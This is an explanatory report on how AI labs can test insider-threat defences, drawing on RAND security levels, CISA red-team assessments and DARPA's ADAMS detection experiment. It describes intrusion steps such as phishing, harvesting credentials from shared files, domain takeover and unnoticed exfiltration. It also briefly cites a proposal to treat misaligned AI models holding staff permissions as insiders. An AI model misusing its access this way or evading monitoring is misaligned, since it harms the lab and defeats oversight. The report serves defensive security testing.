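# Testing insider threat defences at AI labs: simulated theft, sabotage and credential misuse

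## What an insider test is and what it protects

An insider test is an authorised exercise in which people act out theft, sabotage or credential misuse from a position of trust inside an organisation. The aim is to learn whether the organisation's defences would stop or notice a real incident. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors and vendors' staff. Companies that develop advanced AI models, usually called AI labs, have a particular reason to run these tests because much of their value lies in a small number of files and permissions that many people need to work with every day.

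The practice comes from computer security. A red team, authorised to act as the adversary, simulates a harmful act without causing real harm. A blue team, the defenders whose prevention, detection and response are being tested, does its normal work, often without knowing that a test is under way.

### What a lab has to protect

Model weights are usually the most important asset to protect. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on preventing weight theft notes that training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to reproduce such weights has to pay again for the computing power, data and know-how, while a thief who copies them needs only the model's architecture and enough computing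 power to run it. RAND estimated the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Nobody can recall a copy once it is out. RAND counted at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which helps the defender because exfiltration (moving protected data out of the environment where it belongs) takes time and produces traffic that someone can monitor. Egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected network, are based on this idea.

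Research secrets are much smaller than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. An important improvement may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Stolen weights give the thief a working model the same day, while a stolen method gives an advantage that carries over to every later model, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Source code falls somewhere between weights and methods because it is stored in files, which defenders can watch, but the files are small.

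Training data is less exclusively the lab's own. RAND notes that much of it comes from public sources or commercial aggregators, so theft probably hurts most where the lab produced or cleaned the data itself. Altering the data may be more dangerous than stealing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats sabotage of research as a harm separate from theft, in which a person who poisons training data, evaluations or training code can distort the next generation of models. The damage may compound over time and be difficult to detect. The paper also lists a third harm, in which an insider uses a powerful internal model, perhaps a version without safety filters, to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon without stealing or altering anything. A test of theft defences would not detect this kind of misuse.

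A system prompt is the set of instructions that a deployed model receives from its operator before any user's message. A leaked prompt often does only modest harm, because the operator can write a new one, as RAND recommends when private text of this kind leaks. An unauthorised change is more serious, because a few altered words can shift the model's behaviour for every user at once, with no retraining.

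The value of a credential (a password, key, badge or login session) depends on what it gives access to. RAND recounts that in the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other companies, the attackers got in through an outside vendor with access to Okta's systems. The vendor was two organisations away from the eventual targets.

### Four kinds of insider problem

For many years the British government's authority on personnel security used "insider" only for a person who exploits legitimate access, or intends to. In 2023 it widened the term to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge. Martin and Mercer (2025) record this change in *I'm Sorry Dave* but keep to the narrower sense, in which an insider is someone who betrays trust. The wider sense is more useful for testing, because a test examines what a given kind of access allows, and nobody can know in advance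 who will abuse that access.

The malicious insider acts for private reasons such as money, a grievance or a strong belief. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Terry Childs, once the principal network engineer of San Francisco's telecommunications department. Childs had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre network and denied the city control over parts of it.

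Careless insiders mean no harm, but they lose devices, misconfigure storage, talk too freely at conferences or lend a colleague a login. The US government's 2012 definition of insider threat includes them, because it covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several attacks of this kind, including those using exposed credentials and misconfigurations, to be within reach of even the least capable attackers, because they depend on the defender's mistakes and require little skill.

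A recruited or coerced insider works for someone outside the lab. RAND's catalogue of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. According to Martin and Mercer, insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence service, can do the most damage because they combine an employee's access with a professional's planning.

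The fourth case is an outsider who uses an insider's account. The password, key or session is a compromised credential if the owner has not consented to this use, and a shared credential if the owner has. An owner who shares a credential may see nothing wrong with doing so.

A perimeter defence works poorly against all four. Firewalls, login checks and door badges are meant to keep out people who do not belong, but these requests come from a recognised account, often on a recognised device, for a resource the account is allowed to open. A researcher who copies a model checkpoint to steal it leaves much the same log entry as one who copies it for an experiment. Careless employees show no signs of guilt, recruited ones can take advice on how to stay within a normal pattern, and an outsider with a stolen session acts through an account with a history of normal use. Insiders also know the organisation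 and its security arrangements, as Martin and Mercer point out, and may have authority over the people who would otherwise question them. Defenders therefore have to rely on context, such as the amount, the hour, the destination and whether any task calls for the action, and insider tests check whether anyone is looking at it.

Pistillo and colleagues propose extending the term to AI models, which increasingly hold the same permissions as staff. They call for adversarial tests of a model's own conduct, whereas the tests described here start with a person or a person's account.

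### Security levels and attacker categories

RAND has the most developed public yardstick for how demanding a test at an AI lab should be. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, compiled 38 ways of attacking model weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They sorted attackers into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level is the protection needed to thwart attackers in the category with the same number.

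| Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Level meant to thwart it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, no prior access; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access | SL3 |
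| OC4, leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

RAND's security levels do not address insider threats until SL3, although RAND names insiders among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL3 adds an insider threat programme and red-teaming by an elite external team with access to design and code. This red-teaming must include tests of insider threats. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests of employees, along with manual and automated attempts to exfiltrate weights. No one could reach SL5 when RAND wrote, and reaching it would probably require government help.

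The scheme's OC3 category groups a lone employee with a criminal syndicate, on the ground that defending against either costs about the same. An insider recruited and backed by an intelligence service does not fit this category because they combine OC3 access with OC4 or OC5 planning, so testing only against a disgruntled employee acting alone may not cover this case. The scheme is based on expert judgement. Only two of the 32 interviewees were insider threat specialists, although the group as a whole agreed that insiders were a concern. The experts agreed strongly on SL1 and SL2 but less on higher levels, and they differed over the details of SL3, where insider testing begins. RAND describes the benchmarks as informational and says they are not a compliance standard.

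RAND revised the study lightly in June 2024, adding acknowledgements and some material on attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it substantially on 20 July 2026, applying the same structure to research secrets. They kept the attacker categories, listed 44 attack routes, and introduced parallel insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, so that a lab can set separate targets for its weights and its methods. Insider threat programmes again appear at the third level. Participants in their workshop consistently ranked human intelligence (bribery, elicitation, careless talk) as the top concern, which suggests that tests built only around file transfers would miss most of the problem.

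There is still no agreed specification for what a demanding test should contain. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects, and specifications for top-tier security red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing. The paper discloses this conflict and describes an independent review meant to manage it. The ranking is some evidence of demand, but the exact placing is weakly supported because the panel was small and interested parties helped to convene it.

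### Kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their response to a scenario without touching any systems. It is inexpensive, safe and good at exposing confusion about authority, such as who may suspend a senior researcher's account at two in the morning or when to tell the lawyers. It does not test whether the alarm would have sounded, and participants tend to assume that the logs exist and that somebody reads them.

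A canary is a harmless marked file, string or account that defenders plant so that they can notice if someone uses or moves it. RAND's third level calls for similar decoys, under the name honeypots. In a canary test, the testers move the marked file and check whether an alert reaches a person, which tests one path of detection from end to end. They trigger the alert deliberately because a year without alerts may mean that nobody touched the canary or that the alert never worked. Even a successful test covers only the places where defenders have planted canaries.

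An assumed-breach test gives the red team an ordinary insider's access from the start. It examines what that access permits and who notices its use, rather than how an attacker might get in. This is the most direct way to test for insider threats because a real insider starts with the same access. However, red team members do not fear prison, have only weeks to work, and do not know colleagues and their habits as an employee of several years would. Some of these differences make the red team bolder than a real thief and others make it clumsier, so the result is an estimate that may err in either direction.

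In a joint replay, which practitioners often call purple teaming, the red team repeats a known sequence of actions one step at a time while the blue team watches. After each step, both teams check which log recorded it and which alert fired. Replay locates gaps precisely and is useful after a repair for checking whether the fix works. Because the defenders know what is coming, a replay cannot show whether they would have noticed the actions without warning, and its detection times mean little.

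Automating these tests and running them repeatedly can make them more useful. According to RAND, many classified government networks continually test whether systems that should have no connection to the internet can reach it. One expert put the number of unintended connections on such networks at about 300 a year. A yearly exercise would probably miss these connections, which may last less than a day.

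### Red-teaming a company and red-teaming a model

In AI, "red-teaming" more often means questioning a model to try to make it produce dangerous or forbidden answers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares this practice with the older form of red-teaming in computer security, drawing on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the engagement, scanning of systems or exploitation of ordinary software. Company teams publish little, so the gap in practice may be narrower than these counts of published papers suggest.

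Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, because attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through the model or the software around it. They reject the opposing view that AI systems differ so much from other software that borrowed procedures would impose the wrong structure during a period of rapid change. The dispute matters little for insider tests, which examine the organisation around the model, meaning its permissions, logs, approvals and people. Cyber red-teaming methods apply there almost unchanged. Repairs also differ, since many weaknesses in models have no known fix, according to Sinha and colleagues, while a lab can usually withdraw an excessive permission the same day.

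Insider tests and model red teaming overlap on system prompts. An unauthorised change to a prompt shows up in the model's answers, but the failure is in the process that let one person make the change alone. A model red team could find the strange answers without learning how the prompt was changed.

### One exercise from start to finish

A hypothetical lab wants to know whether someone with an ordinary researcher's account could move a file the size of a model out of the training cluster, and who would notice. The steps below follow general practice in security testing.

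Before the test begins, an executive with power over the systems signs a document that names the testers, the dates and the permitted acts. If parts of the system belong to a cloud provider or a landlord, the lab needs their consent too. Without such a document, the testers' acts could look legally like the offence they imitate. The wider agreement, called the rules of engagement, defines the scope, threat model, rules and legal considerations before work starts. Sinha and colleagues describe it as a bargain in which the host sets the goals and grants reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and the red team stays within the agreed bounds.

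The scope here covers one researcher-level account, the training cluster and its network exits, over three weeks. Real weights, customer data and the public-facing service are off limits. The threat profile is a single employee of ordinary skill with no outside help. The lab should record this profile, because a pass doesn't show whether its defences would stop an insider recruited by outsiders.

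A control group then takes charge of the test. Its members are the few people who know the test is running, hold its authorisation and can stop it, perhaps the head of security, a lawyer and an engineer who can restore the cluster. The blue team is not part of this group. Someone in the control group must be reachable at all hours, because a real attack may happen during the test, and defenders who have heard about the test must not mistake the attack for it.

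The group agrees on the stop conditions in advance. Typically, the test stops if production systems slow down, signs of a real intruder appear, a defender is about to take a disruptive step such as shutting down the cluster, or suspicion falls on an innocent colleague. The last condition applies only to insider tests, because an unannounced exercise can lead a manager or the police to question a real person about something the red team did.

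Next, the testers prepare stand-ins that do no damage if they leak. For weight theft, they can use a file of random numbers that has the size and format of real weights and contains a canary. The stand-in needs the same controls as the real asset, including labels and storage rules, or the test won't show how well the real asset is protected. For sabotage, the testers can make a marked, reversible change in an isolated copy of the training code.

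Legal and privacy limits apply because the test takes place among employees. It is safer to create an account for the test than to use a real employee's, which would put that person's name in the logs beside a simulated theft. The red team should not read private messages, or use a colleague's debts, health or family to pressure them, even where someone recruiting a real insider would. Employment and data protection law differ from country to country, and in some places the lab may have to consult staff representatives before it monitors anyone. These limits make the test less realistic, and the write-up should list the attacks they ruled out.

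During the run, the red team keeps a timestamped record of every action, which is needed to calculate how long detection took. The testers then work through that record in reverse to clean up. They delete the stand-in at both ends, close the account, cancel its keys and restore any setting they changed, and a second person checks the result against the record. A forgotten test account is a real weakness because it keeps standing access (permission its holder has all the time) and has no owner to notice its misuse. The control group also tells the blue team, and anyone whose work the test disturbed, what happened.

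### The measures

Two of the five measures that recur in accounts of such tests are whether a control blocked the act and whether a defender learned of it and responded. These are recorded separately because a control may block a transfer without alerting anyone, leaving the insider free to try another way, and an analyst can receive a prompt alert about a transfer that has already finished.

Time to detect runs from the first simulated hostile act to the first alert that a defender acts on. An automatic message that nobody opens does not count. Time to contain runs from that alert until the red team can no longer continue because someone has closed the account, cut the connection or isolated the file. Testers should compare both figures with the time the attack takes. Detection after six hours is a good result if copying takes three weeks, but useless if it takes one hour.

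A report of detection times should also count the acts that defenders missed. Suppose the defenders catch one act after two hours and another after six, and never notice a third during a 30-day test. An average detection time of four hours would be misleading because it leaves out the third act. An accurate record lists two detections, with their times, and one act not detected within 30 days.

A small number of tests can also make defences look better than they are. If defences block all of ten independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because a system that fails that often would pass ten times running in about one series out of twenty. With 300 attempts and no failures, the bound falls to about 1 per cent. Labs therefore have reason to automate any test they can safely repeat, though 300 runs of one script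 provide little evidence of how well the defences would block a different method.

False alarms are alerts about legitimate work, and every other result has to be interpreted in light of them. If 2,000 people have access and a rule wrongly flags one innocent person in 200 each day, analysts face about ten false alarms daily. Suppose the rule also has a 90 per cent chance of catching a real theft. If it does catch one, the true alert is one among about eleven that day. On every other day all the alerts are false, and analysts learn to expect that. Without the false alarm rate, readers can therefore tell little from a detection rate about whether the blue team could keep up the same performance for a year.

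## A long unannounced test: two published US government assessments

AI labs rarely publish full accounts of their red-team exercises, so the most detailed public records of long tests come from other kinds of organisation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, runs red-team tests that last for months and publishes the results without naming the organisation tested. In July 2024 CISA described a test of a large federal civilian agency. In November 2024 CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* described a test of a critical infrastructure organisation. Neither test took place at an AI lab and both red teams began as outsiders, so any conclusions about insiders at a lab are inferences.

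### Five months inside a federal agency

The federal test lasted about eight months in 2023. For five months the defenders did not know about it, and for the other three the red team worked alongside them. A few people at the tested agency, whom CISA calls trusted agents, did know and acted roughly as a control group. CISA has legal authority to test federal agencies with or without notice.

The team got in through an agency web server with a known, unpatched flaw. The team promptly told the trusted agents about the flaw, since a real attacker could have used it too. The agency took more than two weeks to apply the patch, which did not remove the team because it was already inside. The agency also did not examine the affected servers thoroughly. In CISA's view, a proper examination would have found traces of the intrusion and should have led to a full incident response.

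The server belonged to a group of machines running Solaris, an older operating system. The team found an old backup file on it that any user could read, and used the file to recover the weak password of a privileged service account (one used by software rather than a person). The team eventually gained unrestricted access to the whole group of machines and kept it for months, but could not enter the agency's Windows network because it had no credentials there.

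The team therefore sent phishing emails, which trick the recipient into opening something harmful, to staff who regularly dealt with the public. One person was tricked, which gave the team access to an ordinary employee's workstation. The team then found a password file that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts in the file had wide administrative rights, and nobody had changed their passwords for more than eight years. The team used these accounts to eventually gain control of the domain, the central directory that governs accounts and machines across a Windows network. It reached some of the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection, and then used the agency's links with partner organisations to get into a machine at another federal body.

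After meeting its first objectives, the team deliberately made itself easier to notice by using more varied and often cruder methods. The security operations centre, the group that monitors alerts, still did not respond. Security software on individual machines had caught several of the team's tools, including the first phishing file, but the defenders did not always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. A fault in one tool sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic across the network in one afternoon, and the monitoring systems did not classify it as unusual.

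System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the Solaris machines, but the security operations centre knew nothing about it, and the red team could watch them searching and moved elsewhere. A forensics team wrote a report on the original break-in that covered only the vulnerable servers and missed how far the intruders had spread. After five months, CISA told the security operations centre about the test. The five months are therefore not strictly a time to detect, because the defenders responsible for detection had not found the intrusion on their own.

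During the three months of joint work, the red team withheld the names of affected machines and files so that the defenders had to develop their own ways to find them. The defenders responded faster to known techniques, and new behaviour-based detection rules uncovered activity they had missed. The agency removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts as unnecessary and began changing the passwords on the others. It also rebuilt whole clusters of servers from scratch and introduced checks for servers making unusual outside connections.

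### Partial detection at a critical infrastructure organisation

The critical infrastructure organisation had asked for its test, which ran for about three months. The red team first tried to get in and stay hidden, and later tried to provoke a response.

It began with phishing emails to 13 people. One of them ran two malicious files, but a security product that the team did not know about stopped both and raised an alert, which nobody read. The team then found a web shell, a small program for running commands on a web server remotely. The defenders did not know it was there. According to CISA, it was probably left over from the organisation's own vulnerability disclosure programme, under which outsiders look for flaws and report them.

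They did know about the outdated software that had made it possible. The security staff had warned management, which accepted the risk. After a participant in the disclosure programme exploited the flaw, the security staff won support for a protective filter. However, they set it to record attacks without blocking them, and nobody properly checked whether it had solved the problem.

The account running the web server had more rights than it needed, and the team used them to take full control of the machine. This gave it access to a shared drive containing the home folders of hundreds of users, where it found 61 private login keys and a file with a working username and password. Two of the accounts it could now use had full control of hundreds of servers. Within a week the team had lasting access to four servers, and about two weeks after getting in, it controlled the Windows domain. It then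 reached several sensitive business systems but never found a route to the industrial equipment's network.

As at the federal agency, the red team had reported the dangerous entry point straight away. This time the defenders went looking for intruders. They took the affected site off the public internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks they cut off much of the team's access, leaving it with only four machines. The red team and the trusted agents then asked the defenders to stand down and only report what they saw, so that the test could continue. The defenders had succeeded mostly on the Linux servers. They failed to detect the team's main activity in the Windows network, and for several months they didn't notice the team on some older machines without security software.

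One detection is particularly relevant to insider threats. The defenders noticed that a privileged key on a management server was being used to log in to several machines at unusual times and for unusual durations. The key was valid and would not have raised suspicion by itself, but the defenders had a baseline, a record of normal activity, to compare its use with. CISA adds that in a real incident the organisation would have had to shut down that server, causing downtime for hundreds of systems.

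Both organisations received an early warning about the entry point, but only one investigated what an intruder might have done since. The better result depended on that warning, so it is weak evidence of how the defenders would have performed without one.

### Acts meant to be noticed

In the last stage of the critical infrastructure test, the team carried out 13 events designed to trigger a response. Several resemble what an employee with administrative rights might do.

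| Staged act | Reaction that the organisation reported |
|---|---|
| Sending 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside machine | A proxy (a gateway for web traffic) probably blocked the first attempt. A second attempt, in smaller pieces, succeeded. Hours later the defenders blocked the destination and removed the team's access to the machine. |
| Creating accounts with administrative rights over the whole domain | None at first, because the relevant alert was off. Staff switched it on, the team repeated the act and the alert fired. |
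| Creating local administrator accounts on a workstation and a server | An automatic rule removed the rights but left the accounts in place. Nobody detected the act. |
| Using a domain administrator's account to run programs on many machines | None. |
| Locking several administrators out of their accounts in quick succession | The accounts reopened within minutes, probably automatically. No defender responded. |
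| Connecting a domain controller, which runs the central directory, to an outside machine | None. |
| Running simulated ransomware on nine users' workstations | Two users reported it, and the defenders then identified every affected machine. |

Automatic rules undid some of the acts without anyone learning of the attempts, and the defenders responded to the data transfer only after the data had left. The disabled alert took less effort to discover, since the organisation had already built the right detection and one staged event was enough to show that it was not running.

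The organisation itself reported these reactions. CISA says its team could not fully see the responses and had no separate group to help judge them, so where an entry is "none", there may have been a response that nobody reported.

### Two organisations tested at once in 2026

A newer CISA advisory, published on 25 August 2026, describes two simultaneous tests, one at a government services organisation and one at a water utility. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, notes in its summary, *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), that the red teams used nearly identical methods but the two organisations responded very differently.

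According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the utility's staff caught the first malicious file and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. IntelFusions is a little-known outlet, but IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* also puts the time to contain the threat at up to 20 minutes. At the government organisation nobody responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed. IT Pro reports that the organisation's analysts faced a flood of false or unimportant alerts. They dismissed one genuine alert as a false alarm because nobody could work out who owned the server.

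CISA's summary, quoted in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), states that the team took full control of the domain and reached sensitive systems at both organisations. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) presents the utility's result as a pass, which is fair for the attempts to get in. IT Pro explains that the utility's quick reaction forced the team to switch to an assumed-breach test, which starts from an insider's position. The utility's defenders could isolate an outsider in minutes, but someone inside could still take over the network, so a lab should not treat a good result against phishing as evidence that it can stop its own staff.

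### Technical gaps and organisational gaps

An earlier CISA test fits the same pattern. CISA (2023) found that an organisation with mature security detected nothing during the whole assessment, even when the team tried to trigger a response. A request for a second proof of identity did keep the team out of one sensitive system. In the four organisations covered by the later advisories, the team took full control of the Windows domain every time. CISA says such access is not unusual in its engagements and that it rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor the domain's directory quickly and effectively. These few published cases cannot give a failure rate for organisations in general.

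The technical findings mostly concern how far one account or machine could reach. Both 2024 advisories describe excess privilege, passwords or keys in readable files, and weak separation between parts of the network. At the federal agency, an internal server could connect to almost any other machine, whatever its purpose, and most machines could also reach large parts of the internet. The critical infrastructure organisation did better with passwords, and the team failed to crack any of the 115 service accounts it targeted. This helped less than it might have, because the team could take unprotected keys instead.

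The federal agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, and its security software kept quarantined files for 30 days. CISA revealed the test after five months. An investigator who started work then might have found that the records of the first weeks were already gone.

The organisational findings better explain why the intrusions lasted so long. At the federal agency, nobody was clearly responsible for reading alerts every day. Its defenders did not monitor outgoing lookups that translate web addresses, because they believed their parent body was doing so. Responsibility for security tools was split among several groups, and the security operations centre could not update detection rules quickly. At the critical infrastructure organisation, the main failure was that managers knew about a weakness but misjudged what it could lead to.

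More monitoring software would not have solved these problems, and might have made them worse by adding to the alerts that nobody was reading. The two kinds of gap also make each other worse. Weak separation and a lack of approved tools make normal activity messy, which creates more false alarms for analysts to sort through.

The federal agency's defenders were used to catching their own internal red team, which relied on particular methods. CISA's team used different methods and got past nearly all of their detections. Similarly, a lab that hires the same testers each year may see its results improve because its defenders have learned those testers' methods, without being any safer from someone who behaves differently.

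### Where the tests resemble an insider's position

The federal test most closely resembles an insider test after the team took control of the phished workstation. The team then had an ordinary employee's rights and could read detailed information about accounts and machines that was open to every user. The employee who used that workstation could have looked through the same shared drives without any phishing. At the critical infrastructure organisation, some passwords appeared to be in directory entries that every domain user could read.

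The staged events in the table resemble the actions of a different kind of insider, an administrator who misuses the wide powers they already hold. The failure to notice a domain administrator's account running programs across many machines is worrying because such an insider would do little else that they needed to hide.

Other parts of the assessments apply poorly to insiders. CISA's teams installed remote-control software and connected it to machines outside the network, and much of what the defenders caught was that software or its traffic. An employee with a company laptop needs neither the software nor the outside connection, so these tests may overstate how many traces an insider would leave. On the other hand, an insider has a manager and colleagues who may notice a sudden interest in other people's projects, a risk that CISA's teams did not face.

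A lab could adapt the method by starting with a researcher's account and using only the tools that researchers normally have. The red team would work quietly for some months, then carry out increasingly obvious acts until a defender responded, and finally repeat those acts with the defenders. This would show how obvious an insider's actions must be before defenders respond, which a short test with a single act cannot measure. The stages come from CISA's documented practice, but the insider starting point is this report's adaptation.

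### What carries over to an AI lab

AI labs most resemble the tested organisations in their identity systems. A lab also depends on a central directory, service accounts, cloud accounts and login keys, and its automated training and evaluation jobs give it reasons to create many accounts that belong to no particular person. IntelFusions reports that CISA's team found cloud keys with no expiry date at the government organisation in 2026. A fast-growing lab could easily accumulate such keys as projects end and people change teams. It is less likely to have Solaris machines or eight-year-old passwords, so the specific weaknesses in the federal test matter less than the failure to remove access that was no longer needed.

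The findings on logging and alert ownership should also apply to AI labs. Nobody could identify the owner of one server, and the same problem could easily arise in a research cluster where teams set up machines for a few days and then forget them. A lab can test this with little effort by triggering a harmless alert on such a machine and timing how long the analysts take to find the person responsible for it.

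A lab's position is different because frontier model weights run to terabytes, while the mock data in the critical infrastructure test came to 1 gigabyte. At the federal agency, 8 gigabytes of traffic went unnoticed in one afternoon. At that rate, moving one terabyte would take 125 afternoons, or about four months, which is less time than the team spent in the network before CISA revealed the test. The comparison is crude, because a fault caused the traffic and the team was not trying to move a large file, but it suggests that size protects weights only if someone adds up traffic over long periods. Size does not protect research secrets in this way, so the CISA results apply to them more directly.

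CISA's most frequent advice, to record normal behaviour and investigate departures from it, is harder to follow on computing clusters. Researchers start unusual jobs, move large datasets and work at odd hours, so a rule that worked for a management server at an infrastructure organisation might produce constant false alarms in a training cluster. CISA also recommends allowing only approved software and connections, which is practical on machines that store finished weights, where few people need to do anything new, but much harder on machines where researchers try out new code every day. An open research culture also makes access harder to restrict, because colleagues who are expected to read one another's work need permissions that CISA's testers would probably list as excessive.

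Containment may be disruptive in both settings. The infrastructure organisation would have had to shut down a server that hundreds of systems depended on, and a lab might have to stop a training run. A test can show whether the person on duty has the authority to take such a step.

If a lab rents its cluster from an outside provider, the provider may hold some of the logs, and each side may assume that the other is reading them, as the agency's defenders did with their parent body. The federal test touched on this problem only briefly. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely cover attack paths between organisations, because of network ownership, legal agreements and vendors who disclose little. CISA could use its legal powers to follow such a path from one federal body to another, but a lab has no comparable power over its provider and would have to negotiate the right to test that boundary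 before the exercise.

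## Planting simulated insiders in real activity records: the DARPA experiment

CISA's red teams had to break into working networks, which took months and produced only a few events to learn from. An organisation can also test detection without attacking its network, by adding made-up activity to its records. From 2011 to 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, did this in a programme called Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS). A red team added fictional thefts and sabotage to the computer records of about 5,500 real employees, and researchers built software to find them. The exercise tested only the software, because nobody acted out a theft on a live system and no security staff had to respond.

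Defense One's *DARPA program seeks early detection of insider threats* (2011) noted at the start of the programme that organisations usually work out how an employee became a threat only after the damage is done. PRODIGAL, built by the contractor SAIC (later Leidos) and researchers from four universities, was one of the systems meant to detect such threats earlier. *Analyzing Data To Pinpoint Rogue Insiders* (2011) put the project's funding at $9 million over two years.

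### How the red team planted its insiders

The records came from a company that the researchers are not allowed to name. Monitoring software on its workstations recorded logins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing, web browsing and running programs, at about 1,000 events per person per day. The data provider replaced identities with codes, and the researchers did all their work on the records in a closed facility. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes this set-up and the first two months of results.

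CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that studies insider cases, led the red team and based its scenarios on documented attacks. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team scripted the test cases as episodes of a fictional crime series, so that the data would reflect relationships between people as well as file transfers. The team then cast real employees in the roles that best matched their jobs and habits.

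The red team generated records of each character's hostile acts and merged them with the genuine records of the employee cast as that character. The planted acts therefore appeared among the employee's normal work, as a real insider's would. The red team did not cast an employee again once their scenario ended, according to *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014).

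The scenarios covered more than theft. In one, three colleagues collected company secrets to found a competitor. In others, an employee who feared redundancy planted destructive code, an insider with system privileges sold access to outsiders, and a woman used her manager's computer to visit dubious websites. *Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning* (Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips, 2017) also lists three innocent scenarios, including an employee who sends research articles home to read. None of the three appears in the team's published monthly results, so the scores do not show how often PRODIGAL would mistake such behaviour for theft.

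Neither side was supposed to tailor its work to the other's. The red team wrote its scenarios without detailed technical knowledge of the detectors. The detection team received each month's records without knowing which scenarios they contained, who the insiders were or how many there were. The red team handed over the answer key only after the detectors had produced their results.

Each scenario had to begin and end within one calendar month. CERT had found that two thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month, so the rule left out the slowest third. Yet David Bader, one of the project's leaders, said in 2011 that the team was interested in people who "might, over years, head down the slippery slope". The published tests cannot show whether PRODIGAL would have found such people.

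### How the detectors worked

PRODIGAL divided the records into about 150,000 user-days a month, each covering one person's activity on one day. For each user-day it calculated more than 100 features, such as the number of files copied to removable drives or the ratio of web uploads to downloads. It compared these values with those for the same person on other days, for colleagues in similar roles or for the whole company.

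Some detectors examined only one or two kinds of activity, such as file use. The researchers designed others to detect a particular kind of insider, such as an "ambitious leader" who recruits colleagues to help steal intellectual property. A larger group of detectors searched for unusual combinations of behaviour without targeting a particular crime.

One of the most successful detectors in this larger group, relational pseudo-anomaly detection (RPAD), worked as follows:

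1. It took a sample of real user-days and assumed that they were normal.
2. It made an equal number of artificial user-days by drawing each feature separately from the values in the real data. Heavy printing and late logins might each be common, for example, but an artificial day could combine them in a way that no employee did.
3. It trained a classifier to tell the real days from the artificial ones.
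4. It used the classifier to score every user-day, giving a high score to real days that looked like artificial ones.

### Results of the first two months

The main accuracy measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen planted user-day above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In October 2012 the best detectors reached about 0.98.

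A high AUC does not mean that an analyst would find the insiders quickly. In September 2012 the red team planted 13 insiders, who were active on 98 user-days. Senator and colleagues counted how many of those days each detector placed near the top of its list.

| Detector, September 2012 | AUC | Planted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAD, compared with each person's own days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
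| "Ambitious leader" pattern | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |
| File activity | 0.881 | 0 | 17 | 54 |
| Web activity | 0.477 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

RPAD had by far the best AUC in this group, but an analyst with time to check 500 user-days would have found only three planted ones. With the "ambitious leader" detector, the same analyst would have found 43, despite its lower AUC, because it ranked some planted days very high and missed others entirely. Its result was also partly luck, since the main scenario that month was the group of colleagues founding a competitor. The web detector did badly because the planted insiders made little use of the web.

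An analyst may need only one good lead, because finding one member of a group makes it possible to look for the others. In October the red team planted two groups of three colleagues. Their hostile acts made up only about half a per cent of what each of them did that month, but the best detector ranked a day from one group 13th and a day from the other 17th, out of about 150,000. Young and colleagues attribute the detection to a surge in file activity over five consecutive days, divided roughly equally among the three group members.

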